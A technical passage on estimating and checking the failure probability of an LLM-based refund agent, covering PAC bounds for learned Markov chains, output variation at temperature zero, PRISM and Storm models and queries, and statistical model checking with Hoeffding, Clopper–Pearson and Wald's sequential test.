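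The refund agent is much less sensitive to estimation errors because an ambiguous ticket takes about two rounds on average. If the true rate of wrong proposals were 0.21 instead of 0.20, with correspondingly fewer retries, the worst case would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

In *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, Bazille, Genest, Jégourel and Sun (2020) studied how many observations are enough to give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for a learned chain. Under this guarantee, a probability computed from the learned chain is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of observations needed depends heavily on which questions the chain must answer.

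The question that needs the fewest sampled runs is how likely the system is to fail before it returns to its starting state. In the refund agent, the starting state could be the arrival of a new ticket, and the agent returns to it after paying a correct refund. The frequency estimates are enough to answer this question. Bazille and colleagues prove that the failure probability computed from the learned chain exactly equals the fraction of sampled runs that failed, so learning the whole chain needs no more runs than estimating that one probability directly.

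Linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes patterns over whole runs, is at the other extreme. No learning method can guarantee accuracy for every LTL formula at once, however many observations it has, because a slight error in a single transition probability is enough to construct a formula on which the learned chain is badly wrong.

Computation tree logic (CTL) lies in between, and uses "on every path" or "on some path" in place of PCTL's probability thresholds. It allows a uniform guarantee if the engineers know which transitions can occur, as they often do when they wrote the code. PCTL doesn't allow one because of its thresholds. If the true probability is exactly 0.01, an arbitrarily small error can flip the verdict on $P_{\le 0.01}[\dots]$, and this can change the answer for any larger formula that contains it.

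The guarantee for CTL relies on a measure of how long the chain can stay undecided. For a target state $s$, let $R$ be the set of other states from which the chain can still reach $s$. The conditioning number is the probability of leaving $R$ within $\ell$ steps, starting from the state in $R$ where this is least likely. A run leaves $R$ by reaching the target or by moving to a state from which it never can. If the learned chain has the same possible transitions as the real one, and the errors in the probabilities out of each state add up to at most $\eta$, then the error in the probability of reaching $s$ is less than

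$$\frac{\ell\,\eta}{\mathrm{Cond}_s^{\ell}}$$

In the loop above, the run leaves within one step with probability 0.001, and the two errors of 0.0001 sum to $\eta = 0.0002$. The bound is therefore 0.2, while the actual error is 0.1. Bazille and colleagues use a similar loop to argue that their bound is close to the best possible.

The number of observations needed grows with the square of $B$, the largest value of $\ell/\mathrm{Cond}$ over all targets. For the refund agent with ambiguous tickets, $B$ is 10, because a run that has reached *check* has only a 0.10 chance of being decided at the next step. If the engineers want answers accurate to 0.01 with 95% confidence, the paper's stopping rules require about 3,450 runs to estimate only the probability of a wrong refund. Estimating every CTL property that accurately takes about 2.6 million calls from *try* and another million from *check*.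 These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and so many calls would not be worth paying for with a four-state model.

In experiments with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap was usually smaller. A three-state system needed 191 observed transitions for the single failure question and 1,463 for all of CTL. A 200-state system needed about 18,000 for the failure question and 80,000 for all of CTL. The exception was a model of nine components that fail and get repaired, which needed 1,386 for the failure question and almost 1.9 million for all of CTL. To answer questions that begin "if all nine components have failed", the algorithm has to visit that extremely rare state many times. The same problem arises for an agent wherever a dangerous state is rare. Wang and colleagues had a related problem in their driving models, where states persist for a long time and $B$ reached $10^7$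 to $10^8$, so they guaranteed only a single property for those models.

Bazille and colleagues also replace the conventional $\alpha = 1$ with a value that keeps the smoothing error below a tenth of the statistical error. For the 200 calls without a wrong proposal, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha$ would be about 0.04 and the smoothed rate of wrong proposals about 0.0002. Smoothing then does little except keep the transition in the model. The guarantee covers only sampling error, because it assumes that the real system is a Markov chain over the chosen states.

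### What to sample

All the formulas so far assume independent draws from the distribution of calls that the agent will make in use. The prompts should therefore be ones the scaffold produces, with the full system prompt, the tool results and any failed attempts from earlier rounds, because testing with a tidy handwritten prompt would estimate the probability for a call that the agent never makes.

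The same goes for the check. Its 10% pass rate is unreliable if the engineers invented the 50 wrong proposals themselves, because wrong refunds that a person invents may be easier to spot than the language model's own mistakes. The tests of the first call produced 50 wrong proposals, which the engineers should use instead.

PROBGUARD draws its test inputs uniformly by default, and Wang and colleagues note that users can change this if they know the real distribution. Uniform inputs are a reasonable way to reach many states, but the resulting averages depend on the mix of test inputs, as with the pooled refund tickets.

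A subtler mistake is to repeat the same few prompts many times. Suppose the engineers take 10 ambiguous tickets and make 20 calls on each. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two calls on the same ticket, and each ticket has $m$ calls, then $n$ calls in total carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 200 calls are worth about 19, and an interval computed as if there were 200 would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

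The correlation between attempts at the same task can be large in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks, with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of solving a given task five times out of five would have been about 0.5%, but the measured figure was 15.5%. Most of the apparent randomness in the overall success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks, so running a new task improves the estimate of that rate more than another attempt at an old one.

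### Repeated calls at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. If it did, a second call would add no information, and $\rho$ would be 1.

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

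According to He, this comes from the server. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on what other customers are doing. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. When He replaced the relevant routines with ones whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

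These differences can spread further in agents, since each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent's success rate still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten identical evaluations at temperature zero, and lowering the temperature never reduced the variation between evaluations. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), two runs of a baseline agent at temperature zero solved 88 and 91 of the same 100 tasks. The second run failed six tasks that the first had solved, and solved nine that the first had failed.

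Some providers don't let users set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares ten hosted models over repeated tests, and nine of the models have no temperature control. The tenth, fixed at temperature zero, was no more consistent across tests than the others. An engineer who needs to know how much a hosted model's outputs vary will have to measure the variation.

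The variation is much smaller when the answer is a single choice, as with the refund agent's check. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models, which choose among given options and return probabilities. Five models each received 50 comparison questions twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer three times ranged from 92.3% to 100%.

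The returned probabilities were less stable than the choices. In the comparison test, they moved by 0.007 to 0.039 on average between identical requests, depending on the model, and by as much as 0.111 in one case. A scaffold that acts only when the probability exceeds a cutoff can therefore act on one request but not on an identical one if the probability is near the cutoff. Hosted text models also return unstable probabilities. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), GPT-4.1's token probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. Reading token probabilities from a hosted model instead of counting answers removes most of the sampling error but doesn't give an exact number.

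Differences in a model's text matter to the Markov model only if they change the outcome. The 80 Feynman answers might all count as one outcome. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three separate runs. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid cases each time, though not necessarily the same cases. The best evidence for a particular scaffold comes from sending each of a few hundred real prompts two or three times, parsing the answers as the scaffold would, and counting how often the outcome differs. This also gives an estimate of $\rho$.

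Analysts should estimate the probabilities of model calls from counts collected at the temperature the agent will use, because temperature changes those probabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.4% for one agent at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero.

An operator who runs the model on its own servers can make the calls fully repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its method, which also lets the user fix a random seed for each request so that calls at higher temperatures repeat exactly. This makes a test reproducible, but 0.20 is still an estimate of how often ambiguous tickets lead to a wrong proposal. The Markov chain also assumes a fresh draw in every round, but if the refund agent rejects a proposal and then sends the same prompt with the same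 seed, it will get the same proposal back.

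## Exact checking with PRISM and Storm

Every transition in the refund agent now has an estimated probability, so a probabilistic model checker can analyze the agent. Two widely used checkers, PRISM and Storm, read models written in the PRISM language, a small notation for Markov models.

### The refund agent as a program

The whole refund agent fits in a few lines:

```
mdp

module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = try, 1 = check, 2 = right, 3 = wrong

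  [clear]     s=0  -> 0.38:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=1) + 0.60:(s'=2);
  [ambiguous] s=0  -> 0.35:(s'=0) + 0.20:(s'=1) + 0.45:(s'=2);
  [check]     s=1  -> 0.90:(s'=0) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  [stop]      s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "right" = s=2;
label "wrong" = s=3;
```

The keyword `mdp` declares the type of model. A module groups variables with the rules that change them. This one has a single variable, `s`, an integer from 0 to 3 that starts at 0. The text after the two slashes is a comment.

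Each of the next four lines is a command, made up of an action name in square brackets, a condition called the guard, an arrow, and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. The command `[clear]` applies when `s` is 0, meaning the agent is in *try*. The next value of `s`, written `s'`, is 0 again with probability 0.38, 1 with probability 0.02, and 2 with probability 0.60. PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't add up to one, which catches many typing mistakes.

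`[clear]` and `[ambiguous]` have the same guard, so both apply in *try*, and the program gives no probability for either. This is how the language expresses a free choice. Only one `[check]` command is needed because the check behaves the same way for both kinds of ticket. `[stop]` keeps a finished run in its final state, and the labels name the two final states for use in queries.

Changing `mdp` to `dtmc` is an easy mistake to make. A Markov chain has no free choices, so PRISM treats two commands that apply in the same state as equally likely. The program would still run, but it would describe a shop where half of all rounds have an ambiguous ticket, and PRISM would compute the probability of a wrong refund as about 2.1%.

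The query for the worst case is

```
Pmax=? [ F "wrong" ]
```

and `P<=0.01 [ F "wrong" ]` asks instead whether the agent meets the requirement of at most 1%.

### Solving it by hand

Let $x$ be the probability of ever paying a wrong refund, starting from *try*. From *check*, the agent pays the wrong refund with probability 0.10 and otherwise goes back to *try*, so the probability there is $0.10 + 0.90x$. If every ticket is ambiguous,

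$$x = 0.20\,(0.10 + 0.90x) + 0.35x = 0.02 + 0.53x,$$

which gives $x = 0.02/0.47$, or about 4.3%. If every ticket is clear, the same steps give $x = 0.002 + 0.398x$, so $x = 0.002/0.602$, or about 0.33%.

The MDP needs one equation that covers both kinds of ticket:

$$x = \max(0.002 + 0.398x,\; 0.02 + 0.53x)$$

In this Bellman equation, the value of a state is the best, or here the worst, that any available action can achieve. The second expression is larger for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so the worst scheduler always picks an ambiguous ticket, and the answer is 4.3%. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and the best or worst action is rarely obvious.

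### From program to answer

A model checker first builds the set of reachable states. It starts from the initial state, applies every command whose guard holds, and repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. For the refund agent, it finds four states.

It then searches the graph of possible transitions, ignoring the probabilities. Searching backwards from *wrong*, it finds every state from which a run could reach *wrong*. All other states have probability 0, and here the only one is *right*. A similar search finds the states from which some scheduler makes reaching *wrong* certain, and here the only one is *wrong* itself.

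Fixing these values first matters because the equations alone may not determine them. The equation for *right* is $x = x$, which any number satisfies. Sometimes analyzing the graph is enough to answer the query. For example, `Pmax=? [ !(s=1) U "wrong" ]` computes the maximum probability of paying a wrong refund without going through the check, which is exactly 0 because no path does this.

Only *try* and *check* still need values, and there are three common ways to compute them. Policy iteration starts with an arbitrary scheduler, solves the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain, and looks for states where another action would give a higher value. Suppose the initial scheduler chooses clear tickets, so that $x$ is 0.0033. Switching to an ambiguous ticket for one round would give $0.02 + 0.53 \times 0.0033$, or about 0.022, so the algorithm switches. It then solves the new chain,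 gets 0.043, finds no further improvement and stops.

The second way is a linear program, which Volk and colleagues write in a few lines of Python on top of Storm. It minimizes the sum of the state values while requiring each state's value to be at least as large as what each action gives. For *try*, the two requirements are $x \ge 0.002 + 0.398x$ and $x \ge 0.02 + 0.53x$, and the smallest $x$ that satisfies both is 0.02/0.47.

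Value iteration, the third way, sets *wrong* to 1 and every other state to 0, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the previous values of its successors, without solving any equations. For *try*, the first five updates give 0, 0.020, 0.027, 0.033 and 0.036. After $k$ updates, the value is the worst-case probability of paying a wrong refund within $k$ steps, so it rises towards 0.0426. It is within one millionth of that limit after about 25 updates.

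### Stopping too early

Value iteration never quite reaches the answer, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is to stop when no value changes by more than some tolerance, such as $10^{-6}$, but the values may still be far from the answer at that point.

The earlier loop exits to *wrong* with probability 0.0005, to *right* with the same probability, and otherwise repeats, so the true probability of ending wrong is one half. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update raises the value to 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would stop there and return that value. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, it would stop after about 6,200 updates at 0.499, so the error would be a thousand times the tolerance.

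The error also makes the system look safer than it is, because value iteration approaches the probability of the bad outcome from below. An agent that polls a slow job or waits for a person to answer could easily contain a loop like this one.

Volk and colleagues show the effect of the tolerance on Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When they loosen Storm's tolerance from its default of $10^{-6}$ to 0.1, the result is 0.5815. The error is still below 0.1, but the simple stopping rule doesn't guarantee that.

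Sound variants of value iteration keep an upper bound as well as a lower one. Interval iteration runs a second sequence that starts at 1 instead of 0 and decreases, and it stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the loop, the gap between them is multiplied by 0.999 at each update, so getting it below $10^{-6}$ takes about 13,800 updates, more than twice as many as the simple rule used. Apart from rounding errors, the true value is guaranteed to lie between the two bounds.

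The upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose the scaffold resends its question whenever the customer doesn't answer, and the model includes this as a third action in *try* that leads back to *try* with probability 1. The update for *try* then takes a maximum that includes its own old value, which starts at 1, so the value stays at 1. Tools avoid this by finding the parts of the model where a scheduler can stay forever and merging each into a single state without the loop. Removing the loop doesn't change the worst case, because the scaffold never pays a wrong refund if it waits forever.

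Optimistic value iteration saves work by guessing the upper bound. It runs ordinary value iteration, adds a little to each result to form the guess, and applies one more update. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. In the loop, a guess of 0.501 becomes 0.500999 after an update, so 0.501 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.499001 rises, so the method rejects it and continues iterating with a smaller tolerance.

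Sound methods can add little computing time. On the full Orchard model, Volk and colleagues timed ordinary value iteration at 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration at 0.018 and policy iteration at 0.24. The three results agreed to within a millionth. For a model built from a few hundred test calls, the error from stopping early is usually much smaller than the sampling error, but there is little reason to accept it when a sound method adds only a few milliseconds.

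### Round limits, costs and conditions

An engineer who sees 4.3% might first think of limiting the number of rounds. After the last permitted round, the scaffold would hand the ticket to a person. To ask about rounds, the program needs a reward structure, which attaches a number to each visit to a state:

```
rewards "rounds"
  s=0 : 1;
endrewards
```

Storm then accepts the query `Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=5 "wrong" ]`, which computes the worst-case probability of paying a wrong refund within five rounds. The result is 4.1%. The ordinary step bound, `F<=5`, gives 3.6% because it counts steps instead of rounds, and a round that includes the check takes two steps.

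| Limit on rounds | Wrong refund, worst case | Ambiguous tickets handed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 53% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 28% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4% |
| none | 4.3% | 0% |

The round limit is a poor safety measure for this agent. Almost half of the risk arises in the first round, so any limit loose enough to let the agent finish most tickets leaves the risk nearly unchanged. Halving the check's pass rate from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower the worst-case risk to 2.2%, about the same as with a one-round limit, without leaving any ticket unfinished.

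Rewards also give expected resource use. If every visit to *try* or *check* uses one model call, the query `R{"calls"}max=? [ F s>=2 ]` returns the largest expected number of calls before the run ends. With ambiguous tickets, the expected number $e$ satisfies $e = 1.2 + 0.53e$, so it is about 2.55. With clear tickets it is about 1.69. The result is finite only if runs are certain to reach the target. The expected number of calls until a wrong refund, for example, is infinite because most runs end without one.

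A conditional query computes a probability over only the runs in which some other event occurs. In Storm, `Pmax=? [ F "wrong" || F s=1 ]` gives the probability of a wrong refund, given that the language model proposes at least one. The result is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.0426$, or about 13.8%. This is higher than the 10% chance that the check passes a wrong proposal, because after the check catches one, the agent tries again and may make another. In Orchard, the chance of winning falls from 0.63 to 0.32 given that the raven gets within one step of the trees at some point.

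### The worst scheduler

Besides the probability, a model checker can return a scheduler that attains it. For the refund agent, this scheduler chooses "ambiguous" in the state *try*. In a larger model, it is a list with one action for every state. Engineers can use the list to decide which conditions to test most heavily and to check whether the worst case relies on a combination of conditions that never occurs in their logs.

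The engineers can also apply the scheduler to the model, which leaves a Markov chain, and check further properties of that chain. Volk and colleagues do this with the winning strategy for Orchard. A player who follows it has a 0.77 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives, whereas a player who aims only to pick the cherries can reach 0.91.

Some choices in a long scheduler carry no information, because the tool picks arbitrarily between equally bad actions. Volk and colleagues found that the strategy Storm returned for Orchard needed a 15-layer decision tree. They then added hand-written predicates, such as whether apples are the most plentiful fruit, and had another tool search for strategies that a small tree can express. Within a minute it found one that picks whichever fruit has the most left. Engineers who want a readable description of an agent's worst case would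 probably need to write their own predicates.

Bounded queries can also require schedulers with memory, because the worst action may depend on how many rounds remain.

A `Pmax` or `Pmin` query on an MDP resolves all the free choices toward the same goal. Suppose the engineers added an action that sends a ticket to a person, to learn when the scaffold should use it. `Pmax` would compute the probability of a wrong refund when both the incoming ticket and the scaffold's use of the action are chosen to make one as likely as possible, and `Pmin` when both are chosen to make one as unlikely as possible. Neither describes a careful scaffold facing difficult customers, which requires a stochastic game, where two players make choices with opposite aims. The PRISM team has a separate tool for these games, PRISM-games.

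### PRISM and Storm in 2026

PRISM is the older of the two, with releases dating back to 2001. Version 4.4 added interval iteration in 2017, and version 4.8 added models with interval probabilities in 2023. Version 4.10 came out in January 2026 with support for a shared binary format for Markov models. PRISM has a graphical interface, a command line and a simulator for sampling runs. Besides Markov chains and MDPs, it handles several other kinds of model, including ones with real-time clocks and ones where the scheduler observes only part of the state.

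Storm is about a decade old, and its developers emphasize speed and its Python libraries. One of these, Stormvogel, lets users define a model in Python instead of the PRISM language. The user writes functions that return the actions available in a state and the possible next states, and the library uses them to explore the model. This suits agents because the scripts that count outcomes in logs are often already in Python. Storm also supports interval and parametric models, as well as conditional and multi-objective queries, such as finding the longest expected game length among strategies that win at least 60% of the time.

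For a model the size of the refund agent, the choice between PRISM and Storm hardly matters. Storm reads PRISM programs, so an engineer can run the same file through both tools and compare the results. A Python script is more natural when a program generates the model from thousands of recorded runs. TriCEGAR learns its MDP this way and uses Storm. PRISM's interface is easier for writing a small model by hand and stepping through it.

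### The number of states

Both tools need a finite model small enough to process. The number of states grows quickly because each new variable multiplies it. A version of Orchard with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds, four pieces of each and a raven five steps away, has 22,469 states.

Agents tend to have many more variables than board games. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the situation allow about a billion states. If each state has three transitions and each transition takes 16 bytes, storing the model takes about 50 gigabytes before any calculation starts. Using a counter in the program instead of a bounded query to limit the refund agent to five rounds would increase its states from four to 13, with five copies each of *try* and *check* and three ways to end.

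Two techniques help with large models. Decision diagrams store the transitions as a graph that represents repeated patterns only once. For Orchard, 946 nodes represent all 44,954 transitions. Bisimulation minimization merges states whose future behavior is identical, which shrinks Orchard by 95%. Most of that reduction probably comes from symmetry, since the four fruits are interchangeable and can be reordered in 24 ways.

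I expect exact minimization and decision diagrams to help less with models learned from data. In the split by product category, for example, the true probabilities are the same for every category, but the estimates differ by chance. Exact minimization then merges nothing, and a decision diagram has few repeated numbers to share. For agents, the reduction has to come mostly from choosing a good state abstraction before estimating the probabilities.

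### A language model in the scheduler's place

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb let a language model choose the actions in a known MDP. Their tool takes the MDP as a PRISM program, the language model, a PCTL requirement, and two functions, one that turns a state into a prompt and one that turns the model's answer into an action. The two functions are a small scaffold, and the verification result applies to the language model and scaffold together.

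The tool builds the model one state at a time, starting from the initial state. In each state it queries the language model for an action and adds only the states that this action can lead to. Because each reachable state has exactly one action, the result is a Markov chain, and building it takes only one language-model call per state.

The method requires that the same prompt always produce the same answer, because otherwise a state would have no single action. Gross and colleagues ran the models on their own machine with fixed random seeds. They note that they could have checked a model that chooses at random if Ollama, the software they used, had exposed the probabilities of the next tokens.

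They used three standard tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Taxi, it has to reach a gas station before running out of fuel. In Stock Market, it buys and sells shares and goes bankrupt if it has neither money nor shares left. The five language models were small, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the paper includes policies trained on each task by trial and error, using deep reinforcement learning.

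| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the five language models did little better than an agent that moves at random, which falls in about 99% of the time. The trained policy's 0.18 probability of falling in is close to the best possible for an agent that tries to reach the frisbee.

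Mistral almost certainly got its 0 by never leaving the top row. Its Markov chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which is exactly what results if the model always answers "up". The agent then slides left and right along the top row, where it starts, and never falls into a hole or reaches the frisbee. The requirement covered only the holes, so this behavior satisfied it. A second query for the probability of reaching the frisbee would have exposed the problem without any more model calls, because the chain was already built.

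The Taxi results need similar care. DeepSeek-R1's answer contained no valid action in two of the six states in its chain. The parser can fall back on a default action in such cases, which may partly explain the good result. The language models were also doing a rather different task from the trained policy, since their prompt mentioned only fuel and the gas station and left out the passengers. Their chains have at most 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained policy.

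Running the language models took almost all the time. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states of Stock Market, about one second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

The paper shows that exact checking of a language model's decisions is feasible when the environment is small and known. The probabilities it computes have no sampling error, unlike the 4.3% for the refund agent. But they hold for one seed, one wording of the prompt and one version of the model, and a different seed might give a different policy. Hosted models may also give different outputs for the same prompt, as the experiments at temperature zero showed. The prompts contain only the current state, whereas most scaffolds add the history of the run.

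Above all, the environment's probabilities come from the rules of a game. For the refund agent, nobody can write down the probabilities of customers' reactions to each reply, which are a large part of what the engineers want to know. The language models in the experiments are also far smaller than those companies use in agents today, so the results demonstrate the method more than they measure how well language models make decisions.

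Removing the fixed seed would be straightforward in principle. The engineers would query the language model many times in each state and use the action frequencies as estimated probabilities. With 200 calls for each of Llama's 691 states at one second per call, this would take about 38 hours, and the result would be subject to sampling error like any other estimated model.

### How often anyone has done this for agents

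Probabilistic model checking of agents is rare. Dantas and colleagues found that only one of the 38 studies in their review, PROBGUARD, uses a Markov chain or an MDP, while 13 use temporal logic without probabilities. They state that none of the 38 applies PRISM-style PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents, although elsewhere in the review they describe PROBGUARD as using PCTL.

The true number is small but not zero. None of the review's eight main search phrases contains "probabilistic" or "Markov". When the reviewers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. One of them, AgentGuard, learns an MDP of an agent's behavior while the agent runs and checks it with a probabilistic model checker. The review does not cite the grid-world experiments or TriCEGAR.

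Dantas and colleagues recommend learning a Markov chain from recorded runs and using PRISM to check PCTL requirements on it. They consider this a feasible and direct extension of PROBGUARD. TriCEGAR already does something similar, using an MDP and Storm.

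## Statistical model checking by simulation

Unlike exact checking, statistical model checking does not need the whole model in advance, only a way to produce runs. It generates many runs, measures the fraction that break the requirement, and calculates how far that fraction might be from the true probability. For an agent, the runs can come from the agent itself or from a Markov model fitted to test results. Both methods are called statistical model checking, but the first estimates how often the agent breaks the requirement, and the second estimates how often the fitted model does.

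### Runs of the agent and runs of the model

To sample the real agent, the engineers start the scaffold in a test environment, give it a ticket, let it call the language model until it stops, and record whether it paid a wrong refund. They don't have to define states, estimate transition probabilities or make a Markov assumption. If two failed attempts in the prompt make the third attempt worse, the count of wrong refunds already includes that effect. The engineers need independent runs on realistic tickets, a dummy payment system, and a reliable way to judge whether each refund was right. They also pay for every model call, about 2.55 per run if all tickets are ambiguous. Bjarnason and colleagues sampled coding agents in this way, with 60,000 runs and "solves the task" as the requirement.

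To sample the fitted model, a short program starts in *try* and draws each next state at random from the table of probabilities. This takes no model calls, so a million runs need almost no compute. With ambiguous tickets, a million runs would estimate the chain's 4.3% probability of a wrong refund to within about 0.04 percentage points.

But those million runs can't show whether the agent's true risk is 4.3%, because the simulation only reuses the test results behind the table. If the real check passes a fifth of wrong proposals, the true risk is 8.2%, but the simulation will still give an estimate near 4.3%. The original tests determine how far the true risk could be from 4.3%.

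PRISM or Storm can solve a model this small without sampling error, so simulating the chain is pointless. Simulation helps when a fitted model is too large to store. PRISM's simulator draws paths directly from the program without building the set of states, and the number of runs depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the model.

The fitted model has one advantage over sampling the agent because it lets engineers choose which step to test. A run on clear tickets sends a wrong proposal to the check only about 3% of the time, so they would need about 1,500 such runs to see the check handle 50 wrong proposals. Testing the check separately takes 50 calls if they already have the wrong proposals.

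Logs of past runs are a cheaper source of evidence than new runs. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* presents an algorithm that draws conclusions from recorded runs of systems that can't be run on demand. Engineers can't collect more runs when the evidence is weak, so they can't choose the probability of error in advance.

### How many runs are enough

Each run either pays a wrong refund or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to whole runs just as it did to single model calls. To estimate the probability to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

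$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. On ambiguous tickets, these would use about 47,000 model calls. An error of 0.05 needs only 738 runs, because the number falls with the square of the precision. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a page of the tool's manual, lists this formula under the name APMC, one of four methods the simulator offers.

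The formula is safe but requires more runs than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against using it to estimate probabilities. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. It needs that many when about half the runs fail, and far fewer when failures are rare.

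The engineers can use this without knowing the rate beforehand by sampling in two steps. Suppose they allow a 1% chance of error for a pilot of 500 runs, and 21 of those runs end in a wrong refund. They can then conclude that the rate is below 7%. With the remaining 4% chance of error, about 2,850 further runs are enough to estimate any rate up to 7% to within 0.01. The total is about 3,350 runs, roughly a third of 9,701.

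Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, looked for similar savings when engineers estimate each of a model's transition probabilities separately and then bound the answer. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson or a corrected Wilson score interval reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. The gain is smaller than for a single probability because the error allowance must cover many transitions, and Hoeffding's disadvantage shrinks as each transition's share gets smaller. The two intervals performed about equally well in these tests, but Budde and colleagues warn that the corrected Wilson interval can fall slightly short of its stated confidence for probabilities near 0 or 1, so Clopper–Pearson is safer for rare failures.

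The larger reductions in sampling came from ignoring probabilities that don't affect the answer. On nine benchmark problems, Meggendorfer and colleagues matched the precision of the standard method with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. One of their techniques treats a group of states as a single step and estimates only where runs leave it. In the refund agent, the group would be *try* and *check*, which runs leave only for *right* or *wrong*. The engineers would then estimate two probabilities instead of seven: the chance of ending in *wrong* with clear tickets throughout, and the same chance with ambiguous tickets throughout. They would estimate both by sampling whole runs, so the best approach in this case is not to model the steps inside the group.

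Showing that a failure is very rare still takes many runs with any of these methods. If the engineers see no wrong refund in 299 runs, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To claim that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Many tools sample until they reach a precision the user has set. MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker that connects to existing simulators, adds batches of runs until the confidence interval is narrower than the target (Blando, Fagiolo et al., 2026, *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*). This saves runs when results vary little, but it can stop too early.

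Suppose a program first looks at the results after 30 runs of the refund agent on ambiguous tickets. If the true rate of wrong refunds is 4.3%, there is a 27% chance that none of the 30 runs ends in one. The width of the textbook interval depends on the variation in the results, so in that case the width is zero, and the program would stop and report a probability of exactly 0.

This method, due to Chow and Robbins, reaches its stated confidence only in the limit of ever finer precision. Budde and colleagues list it as MultiVeStA's default. Of the ten tools in their survey that can stop at a set precision when estimating a probability, only two used a method that provably reaches its stated confidence, and both used the wasteful formula above. Computing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stopping when it is narrow enough doesn't guarantee the stated confidence either, because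 the chance results that make the interval narrow also pull the estimate away from the true probability. The engineers should fix the number of runs in advance, use the two-step method, or use a test designed for early stopping.

### Wald's sequential test

Often engineers only want to know whether the failure rate is acceptable. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks this one run at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) introduced the test to model checking.

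Suppose the shop would accept a failure rate of 3% and reject one of 5%. After $n$ runs with $f$ failures, the test compares how well the two rates explain the results:

$$R = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.03}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{0.95}{0.97}\right)^{n-f}$$

$R$ starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by about 0.979, and each failure multiplies it by about 1.67. Let $\alpha$ be the allowed probability of rejecting an agent that fails 3% of the time, and $\beta$ the allowed probability of accepting one that fails 5% of the time. The engineers accept the agent when $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$ and reject it when $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$. Otherwise they run it again. (Younes and Simmons print these two rules the wrong way round.)

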